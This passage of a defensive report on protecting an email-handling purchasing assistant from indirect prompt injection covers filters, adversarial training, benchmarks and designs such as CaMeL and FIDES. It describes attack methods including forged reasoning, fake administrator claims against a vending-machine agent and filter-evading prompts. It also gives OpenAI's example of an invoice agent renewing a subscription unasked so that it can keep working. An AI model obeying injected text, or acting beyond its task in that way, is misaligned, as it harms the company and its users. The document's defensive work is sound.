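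Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote injections and saw how the assistant responded. The researchers report that people beat every challenge. Contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

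The 90% figures come from tests on 2025 models, in which the attackers had more information than most outsiders have. The search received the filter's confidence score after each try, and the contestants could see the assistant's tool calls.

Tests in 2026 gave attackers less help and found lower success rates, but filters still did much worse once the attack adapted. He and colleagues tested seven defences, including PromptGuard, PIGuard and Spotlighting, against attackers who saw only how the assistant behaved. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful static attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap is less certain than it looks, because the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. The researchers were also promoting their own defence. In a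 separate test on another older model, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) saw success against PIGuard rise from zero to 28% in *AutoDojo*.

Two other tests looked at whether filters catch the attacks that matter most. *MUZZLE* (2026) tested several well-known detectors, including Protect AI's and PromptGuard, on injections that an automated attacker had found against web-browsing agents. The detectors did poorly, although their developers had reported near-perfect results for all of them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) took injections that detectors had missed, tried them on live models, and found that the detectors had let through most of the attacks that worked. A filter's score can mislead a buyer because it counts every attack equally, including many that the assistant's model would have ignored anyway.

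These results make it unreasonable to assume that a filter's score on old attacks will hold against someone working to get past it. None of them shows how well the best current filter would protect the best current model.

### A 1% chance, a hundred times

A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious problem, because an email costs almost nothing to send. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of getting past the filter and hijacking the assistant. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. After 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

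An attack success rate of 1% is realistic. In the 2025 contest, about 1% of all submissions, including those from beginners, succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with PromptGuard in front of it.

This calculation holds only if the tries are independent, and real ones seldom are. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so 100 emails may count as a single try unless the attacker varies the text. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the calculation suggests, because later tries are more likely to succeed.

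The defender can also lower the attacker's chance of success. If someone notices the first dozen blocked emails and cuts off the sender, the attacker may never get to send the hundredth. A filter that explains its rejections helps the attacker improve the next email, so it is better to hold suspicious mail without replying. Neither measure works against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the same assistant and sends the company only the version that worked.

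### Why three filters may be little better than one

Companies that are unhappy with one filter often add another. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that an attack passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At 10 attacks a day, one gets through about every 100 days. But if all three fail on the same attacks, they protect the company no better than one filter would, and about one attack gets through every day.

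Most real combinations fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same input. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are uncorrelated, the miss rates multiply, and 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation is 0.4, the share rises to 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.6%, which is better than one filter alone but more than four times the uncorrelated rate.

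Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found correlations of about this size in checks on an agent's proposed actions rather than on incoming text. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. Using judges from different companies closed little of that gap, apparently because language models tend to fail on the same cases regardless of which company made the model.

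A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and a judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, which is about the product of the two rates. This supports the argument in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) that several different kinds of check are harder for an attacker to evade at once than a stronger version of one check.

Fixed rules also have limits. In Yang's study, the rules had been tuned on some of the test cases. They missed 53% of dangerous actions in an outside collection about cloud systems, which they were not written for. Adding rules for cloud systems cut those misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. A filter can therefore catch more on its own without making the combination of filter and judges safer.

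Yang's test also had no attacker adapting to the checks. An adaptive attacker searches for a text that passes all the filters, rather than sending a random sample of attacks and hoping that the filters fail together. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested filters against jailbreaks on an older open-weight model, and their results show how much the attacker's choice of prompt matters. One filter, which looks for improbable strings of words, blocked every prompt that ended in the kind of gibberish gradient search produces, but none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. This filter would score 90% on a vendor's test set in which nine in ten attacks contained gibberish, yet it would stop no attacks from someone who used a language model to write the text.

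False alarms increase as a company adds filters. Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless emails a day and each filter wrongly flags 1% of them. One filter flags 100, and three filters together flag nearly 300 if their mistakes are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards one at a time and estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of their harmless test requests. When they ran all seven together, the safeguards refused 83%.

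### The case for having one anyway

Most of the injections researchers have caught in real use are crude, and filters can stop crude attacks. In the 2025 test, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. Nasr and colleagues showed how filters fail, but they still call filters useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. Adding a filter doesn't require changing the assistant's model, and a small classifier costs little to run on each email. When a new attack starts circulating, a company can add a rule for it the same day, while retraining a model takes much longer.

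Filters also provide warnings. PIGuard raised the median number of tries before the first success from 13 to 46, and in a live system each blocked try could leave a record. Several suspicious emails from one supplier's domain in a week would be worth a phone call, even if none worked. *Prompt Security in Enterprise AI* (Bali, 2026), written for the security company Darktrace, recommends monitoring prompts as a starting point for this reason. Bali also points out that a prompt does not show what the assistant did next, so the company needs a record of the assistant's actions as well.

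Filters are most dependable when they look for something exact. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses for an assistant's secrets against an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

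Checking for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether an email is malicious. The purchasing company could use a similar check to keep its passwords and API keys out of outgoing messages. The check would help less with contract prices, because a price is a number and the assistant has good reasons to send numbers to suppliers.

### When to buy one and how to read its score

A filter is worth buying if the company can tolerate the attacks that get through. It can't yet tolerate them with the purchasing assistant, which can search every contract and email any address. The 95% filter lets an injection reach the assistant every two days. A 99% filter would let one through every ten days, which is still far too often if one success can expose the company's prices. The company should restrict what the assistant can do before spending money on better detection.

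Before buying, the company should run the filter on its own mail for a few weeks without letting it block anything. The trial will show how many alerts the filter produces and which suppliers' mail it would have blocked. It should include contracts, order changes and security notices, since these contain the kind of language that triggers filters. If the assistant already has a built-in classifier, a second classifier of the same kind will probably add less than fixed rules or a check on outgoing messages.

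Somebody also has to read the alerts. In Yang's study, one judge often sent doubtful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. A company with nobody to handle the referrals would get the higher miss rate, even if the vendor advertises the lower one.

A detection rate means little unless the buyer knows how the vendor measured it. The buyer should ask whether the attacks were static or adapted to this filter, how many tries the attacker had, and which model the filter was protecting. The buyer should also ask how often the same attacks worked with the filter switched off, because a model that resists most attacks on its own can make any filter look good. If the vendor tested only with old attacks, the score doesn't show how well the filter will stop new ones.

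The filter's confidence in its verdict on a single email can also be misleading. *Confidently Wrong* found that detectors could be badly overconfident about the attacks they missed, even when their confidence matched their accuracy overall. Harmless messages are so common that those errors barely affect the average. A month without alerts does not show that nobody attacked the assistant either, because an injection that passes the filter is logged as ordinary mail.

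## Choosing a model trained to resist injected instructions

When an injection gets past every filter, the company depends on the model to ignore it. Developers now train models to ignore injections, and the best models of late 2026 resist them far better than those of a year earlier. A company that builds its own assistant can usually choose the model, and one that buys a finished assistant can at least ask which model it uses. But the same model can look nearly immune in one test and fail a third of the time in another, so the buyer has to know how to interpret the test results.

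### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by messages from the developer, then the user, then tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. An email that the assistant retrieves arrives as tool output, so a command inside it should not override anything Priya or her company has asked for.

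The model learns this ranking by practicing on conflicting messages. In one exercise, a high-ranking message gives the model a secret PIN and forbids it to reveal any digit, and a lower-ranking message tries to extract the PIN. A program rewards the model if the PIN doesn't appear in its answer. After many such exercises, the model tends to obey the higher-ranked message, but this is a learned habit that no software outside the model enforces. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by the style of the text.

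Adversarial training makes the exercises harder by including real attacks, which may come from human testers, other language models or attempts on live products. Collections of these attacks are small, so a model can learn to resist the attacks it was trained on but remain vulnerable to new ones, like a filter that blocks only known attack patterns.

### GPT-Red: attacker and defenders train together

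OpenAI's answer, published in July 2026, was to train a model to produce new attacks continually. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model.

Each round of training gives a defending model an ordinary task, such as searching a mailbox, and GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out an API key. GPT-Red may edit only text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of one email. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the software inserts the text and the defender carries on with its task.

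GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The defender's reward must include completing the task because a model rewarded only for resisting could learn to ignore everything it reads. The training then adjusts both models. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find others. Early in training, it wrote blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it discovered forged reasoning, a technique that Ye and colleagues found independently.

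In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, so it had to look for what worked on each. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

The researchers also tried GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that takes customers' messages in Slack. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included fabricated details indicating that the message came from a trusted administrator. Ranking instructions by source gives little protection if the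 model infers the source from text the sender can write.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training. The easiest test replayed attacks people had written for a public contest in 2025. None succeeded, though the automatic grader mistakenly recorded one success. In a harder test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest's scenarios and could revise them after each try. Fewer than 4% of its attempts worked. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it normally puts around the model, so a real attacker should do worse against the full product.

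On other held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks. These sets included the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks (the weaker half was used in training) and agentic coding, a field left out of training entirely, in which the model works on software with access to files and tools. Grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%, and the researchers chose many of these attacks for their strength, but nearly half of the attacks in the hardest set still got through.

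The results suggest that the training taught GPT-5.6 more than a list of known attacks, because the model improved on coding tasks that were not in its injection training. It resisted forged reasoning typed into a chat 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had learned the instruction ranking without GPT-Red's attacks. But both that test and the exercise with the 4% result used attacks from GPT-Red, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never learned to look for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge less training on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks, and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

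### What a public contest adds

The 2025 contest involved a much wider range of attackers. Gray Swan, a company that develops tests of how well AI systems resist attack, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

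Newer models have replaced most of these, but the contest still shows how much a score depends on what the testers count. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in the final answer. In one, a user asked for urgent emails, and a marketing message contained an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the answer. Robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts. The purchasing assistant answers suppliers at night with nobody reading its replies, so the higher figures, which count every harmful action, are the relevant ones for that company.

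Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes the result even more. Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of attempts, but attackers beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, the attacks succeeded 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against a strong one.

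A buyer can't infer a model's resistance from its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think each developer's training methods matter more.

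Unlike a stranger emailing a company, the contestants saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message to do it. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, which may have made some of them easier to fool. Several people who co-wrote the paper work for companies whose models were tested, although the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

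### Figures for the models on sale in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, shows that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries in automated tests with GPT-Red. If the purchasing assistant received ten injections a day, each as effective as those in the test, one would succeed about every two and a half days at the lower rate and about every seven weeks at the higher rate.

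The same report includes a less reassuring result from an outside test. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026 and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. Both tests show a real improvement, but only Gray Swan's measures the chance of success over several attempts.

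Anthropic reports similar progress. In its safety report for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic says the model's largest gains over Claude Opus 4.8 in its tests of agents were in resistance to injection. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a web browser. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

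The summary of a system card can be selective. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that, despite this reassuring headline, the same system card shows the model and its safeguards to be less effective at blocking injections. Both can be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic's summary also says that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Buyers should therefore look for the test closest to their planned use rather than rely on the headline result.

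The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows a chapter on adversarial robustness that covers jailbreaks, with sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm. Those results concern what users can get the model to produce, not how it handles a malicious email. To assess that, a buyer can use Google DeepMind's agent-swarm study, in which Argon withstood the full attack in 66 of 100 scenarios, and a comparison from outside Google.

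That comparison is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026. PromptArmor started from a public collection of professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. The attacks tried to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. The table lists some of the 22 models and the share of test cases in which the attacks succeeded against each. PromptArmor marks the results "k=5", which normally means five attempts per case.

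| Model | Attack success | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The wide gaps in the table are probably real, although PromptArmor sells AI security services and benefits when every model looks vulnerable. It also advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. But PromptArmor has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another, and its figures, like OpenAI's, show GPT-6 Astra to be much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

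The small gaps between models' scores may not be real. The margins of error for Argon, Astra and the two Claude models overlap, and the models rank differently on other tests. Opus 5 did better than Astra in the Gray Swan results their developers reported (2.0% against 8.5%), though the sets of attacks may have differed. Astra did slightly better on FrontierBreach. It makes little sense to pay more or switch suppliers for such a small gap.

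The top model may also be unavailable. When Google announced Carbon on 28 October, it gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders and promised a wider release later (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). A buyer who can't get Carbon should look at the figures for Argon rather than assume all Gemini 4 models perform alike. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash failed about five times as often as Argon, so a vendor that uses a cheap model to read incoming mail and a strong one to write replies exposes the weaker model to text from strangers.

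### Will training make these attacks rare?

People who expect training to solve most of the problem can point to steady gains across developers and to failed attacks. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. Willison writes that the labs' training appears to make these attacks much harder.

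Wallace and colleagues expect the gains to continue because a stronger defender gives the next attacker better practice, and that attacker then produces better training material for the next defender. If this works, each new model should take more effort to attack than the last. Many criminals would go back to tricking people once an injection took thousands of attempts, even if it could still succeed.

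However, eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI, while using this kind of training to strengthen the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, said the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. GPT-5.6 had no genuine failures against the human attacks from 2025, but later attacks selected by Gray Swan had a 27.0% chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, and PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against it in a third of cases. Attackers improve too, because they can use each new model as it comes out.

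Much of the disagreement is about whether models learn a general rule, such as "text from a tool has no authority", or only a growing list of tricks. GPT-5.6's results on coding tasks support the first view, because its injection training did not include such tasks. The vending machine and the later contest attacks support the second. Models have most likely learned part of the rule, which would explain why they resist most new attacks but not all.

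Neither side has evidence that justifies relying on the model alone. Even a success rate of 0.21% per query is too high for the purchasing assistant while it can email the contracts to anyone. Dziemian and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also call for defences outside the model that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it. The company should still buy the more resistant model. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds in both outside tests. Many filters achieve less, and switching models doesn't delay any genuine mail.

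### Which figures to ask the vendor for

The buyer should ask for the attack success rate after one attempt and after many. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 98% after 20. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so the vendor has to measure the rate for 200 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one. As with a filter, the vendor should also say whether the attacker could revise the text between attempts.

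The type of task can matter more than the choice of model. In the same report, attacks in a coding environment never succeeded against Opus 4.6, the model that kept its secret through 6,000 emails. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The company in the example should therefore ask for results on an assistant that can read and send email. If the assistant also opens attachments as images or operates a web browser, the company should ask for separate figures for those tasks.

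Vendors should report each figure with defences on and off. The figure without defences shows what the model itself contributes, while the figure with them is closer to what customers get if they have the same defences. Safeguards lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. A developer's own app may include protections that a company doesn't get when it connects to the model directly. In OpenAI's tests of office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced that to 8.0%. OpenAI supplies this policy to users by default, so a company building its own assistant should check whether it has to add one. It should also check the model's reasoning setting, since PromptArmor tested at medium effort and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6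 at roughly high effort.

Finally, the buyer should ask how much useful work the model completed during the same tests. A model can resist every injection by ignoring whatever suppliers write, but it would then be useless in a purchasing department, where suppliers legitimately ask for things such as a signed form, a corrected order number or a reply by Friday. The company can run a few hundred old emails containing such requests through each candidate model, count how many it handles correctly, and repeat the count with harmless injections added to some of them. If a model does well on the clean emails but abandons the task whenever it notices an injection, anyone who can email the company can stop the assistant from working.

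## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, ten injections a day would still hijack the purchasing assistant about once every seven weeks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem a company solves and then moves on from. The defender therefore has to plan for the model obeying an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker can use an injection to make an agent do anything it can do for a user. The purchasing assistant can currently open every file the purchasing manager can open, and it can email anyone, so an attacker who hijacks it can do the same.

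### Smaller permissions, for less time

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The purchasing company can start by giving the assistant its own account, instead of the manager's, with access to contracts and orders but not old salary files.

Reading and writing should be separate permissions, even when one connector provides both. The purchasing assistant has to read contracts but has no reason to edit them, so its account should have read-only access to them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that an update may let a read-only connector write. The company should keep any new action switched off until someone has reviewed it.

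Companies can also limit permissions to a single task. OpenAI recommends starting each task with a token that records who asked for the work and what it covers. Software exchanges this token for a credential that works on one system for a short time, and keeps the credential out of the text the model reads. For a reply to a steel supplier, the credential would open only that supplier's contract and expire within minutes. The expiry prevents someone who steals the credential from using it later, but an injection acts while the credential is still valid, so the narrow scope matters more against a hijacked assistant.

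OpenAI's guide also describes a case that ordinary permissions would miss. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the agent's limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. To stop this, the payment system would have to check that each payment belongs to an invoice in the agent's task. OpenAI advises placing such checks as close as possible to the effect they limit, because a rule in the payment system still works when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

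### Fewer ways out

An assistant with narrow permissions can still leak whatever it is allowed to read. To limit leaks by email, the mail server can refuse any recipient outside an approved list, whatever address the model supplies. When the assistant is answering a supplier's question, that list should contain only the address on record for that supplier. A list of all the company's suppliers would be too broad, since it would include any dishonest ones.

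Chat answers need a similar restriction. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through services on Microsoft's list of approved addresses, so the safest rule is to load no outside images and to remove outside links. If an assistant has to fetch web pages, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests limiting it to addresses returned by trusted sources and never letting it visit one it constructed. An assistant that writes its own address can include confidential data in it, such as a contract price, so restricting it to existing addresses means it can leak far less.

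OpenAI offers a version of this restriction in ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also switches off web images, deep research and agent features, according to Lundy's *Inside ChatGPT’s New Agent Security Strategy*. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting in June, when OpenAI was extending it to personal and small-business accounts. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that an injection can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make the answer wrong. It also says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which implies that it considers the lost features worth more to them than the protection.

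### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule applies this reasoning to a whole design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

The list resembles Willison's three conditions, but its last property also covers changes inside the company, such as deleting a file, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work unsupervised and should at least have human approval or another reliable check.

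An agent can switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, as long as it can't switch back. Priya's assistant could search the web for steel prices while it has no access to company data, then lose all outside communication before it opens the contracts. If a web page it had read contained injected instructions to leak contract prices, the assistant would have no way to send them.

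The rule is a quick test, and the purchasing assistant's night-time replies fail it because they combine a stranger's email, private contracts and outgoing mail, with nobody awake to approve anything. Meta concedes that background processes like this are hard to fit within the rule. The rule is also too coarse to help with a redesign. It treats a supplier's own contract and a rival's contract alike as private data, although sending a supplier its own payment terms does no harm. Meta adds that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give a user false information.

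### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, can allow all three properties because it controls how they combine. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to find the delivery date in a steel supplier's latest email and send that date to the warehouse.

1. A planning model reads Priya's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to the warehouse.
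2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. The interpreter stores the date as a variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks the records of the values involved and allows or refuses the call.

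A hidden instruction to forward the contracts may well fool the model that reads the email. But that model cannot call tools, and the program has no step that forwards contracts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that tool calls stay within a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which existing branch of the plan the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

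A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan extracts Bob's email address from a channel's messages and sends Bob a note. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a different address, and the program would run as planned but send the note to the wrong person. The policies in the last step are meant to stop this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, and injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one group of tests. None succeeded with the checks on. A buyer whose vendor advertises a CaMeL-style design should ask which policies come with it.

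CaMeL also can't protect the assistant when the user tells it to obey a document. In two of those reruns, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so that it could do whatever the file asked, and the attacker only had to put instructions in the file. CaMeL's stated scope excludes such cases. The same few cases got past three other designs, and *The LLMbda Calculus* takes this as a sign that the whole approach has a limit. An email that gives a false delivery date also gets through, because the warehouse receives exactly what the email said.

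Connecting several agents can create another gap, even when each one is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL with no data policies set. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent never showed the database text to its planning model, but it pasted the summary, which contained an attacker's instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix.

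### FIDES: labels on everything the assistant reads

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the assistant plan as it goes along and restricts it according to what it has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it. When the assistant combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people on every source's list may read it. If staff and supplier A may read one contract, and staff and supplier B may read another, then for a comparison of the two:

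{staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}

The assistant could show this comparison to Priya but could not send it to either supplier.

Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call with real consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's reader list. In later tests, Microsoft's researchers let a tool send data if either rule was satisfied, so that a user could deliberately share something with a new person. At night no user is present to make that choice, so the purchasing company should require both rules to be satisfied.

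If the assistant read an email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would block most useful actions. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can have a model without tools summarise the contents into another variable, then send that summary to a recipient the user chose. It can also ask a question with a limited answer, such as whether the email requests a meeting. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its later actions then count as untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that CaMeL does not give its planner this choice.

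Reader lists also catch honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft, an agent answering a user's email reads one colleague's preview of the quarterly sales figures and another colleague's question about sales. The second colleague is not supposed to see the figures yet. A reply based on both emails has only the user on its reader list, so the agent cannot send it without asking.

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly to a place where the attacker can read it. An attacker may still learn a little from which actions the assistant takes, or from their timing. FIDES also does not guarantee that the content is true. For example, the model that summarises an email can follow an instruction to return an empty summary, and the assistant will pass it on.

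The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied the untrusted label to every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a company can't know which fields future attackers will choose. Microsoft's version of FIDES for its Agent Framework, announced in May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. GitHub's experimental labels mark everything from private repositories as trusted. If the purchasing company treated its contract folder the same way, an appendix written by a supplier would count as trusted. The company should mark data as untrusted unless someone has a reason to trust it.

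With the checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests that broke its policies, while a basic agent without them fell for 152. But it also completed fewer ordinary tasks when there was no attack. With the older GPT-4o, the share completed fell from 75% to 59% in the office setting and from 99% to 53% in banking. The larger drop in banking may be because the right next step depended on what the agent read in 44% of banking tasks, compared with only 5% of office tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. Some other failures happened because GPT-4o handled the variables badly, and these were rarer with o1, a model trained to reason.

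These designs have begun to reach products, but only as experiments. Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for programmers, and GitHub Copilot CLI includes an optional version that covers only some tools. *Flowsh* (November 2026) applies the same kinds of label to a command shell for agents. The purchasing manager built the company's assistant in Copilot Studio, so the company would probably have to rebuild the assistant to use Microsoft's released code.

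### AttriGuard: would the assistant have done this anyway?

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) lets the assistant read everything and tests each action just before it happens. The method is based on the idea that a legitimate action follows mainly from the user's request, with outside text supplying details, while an injected action is caused by instructions in that text.

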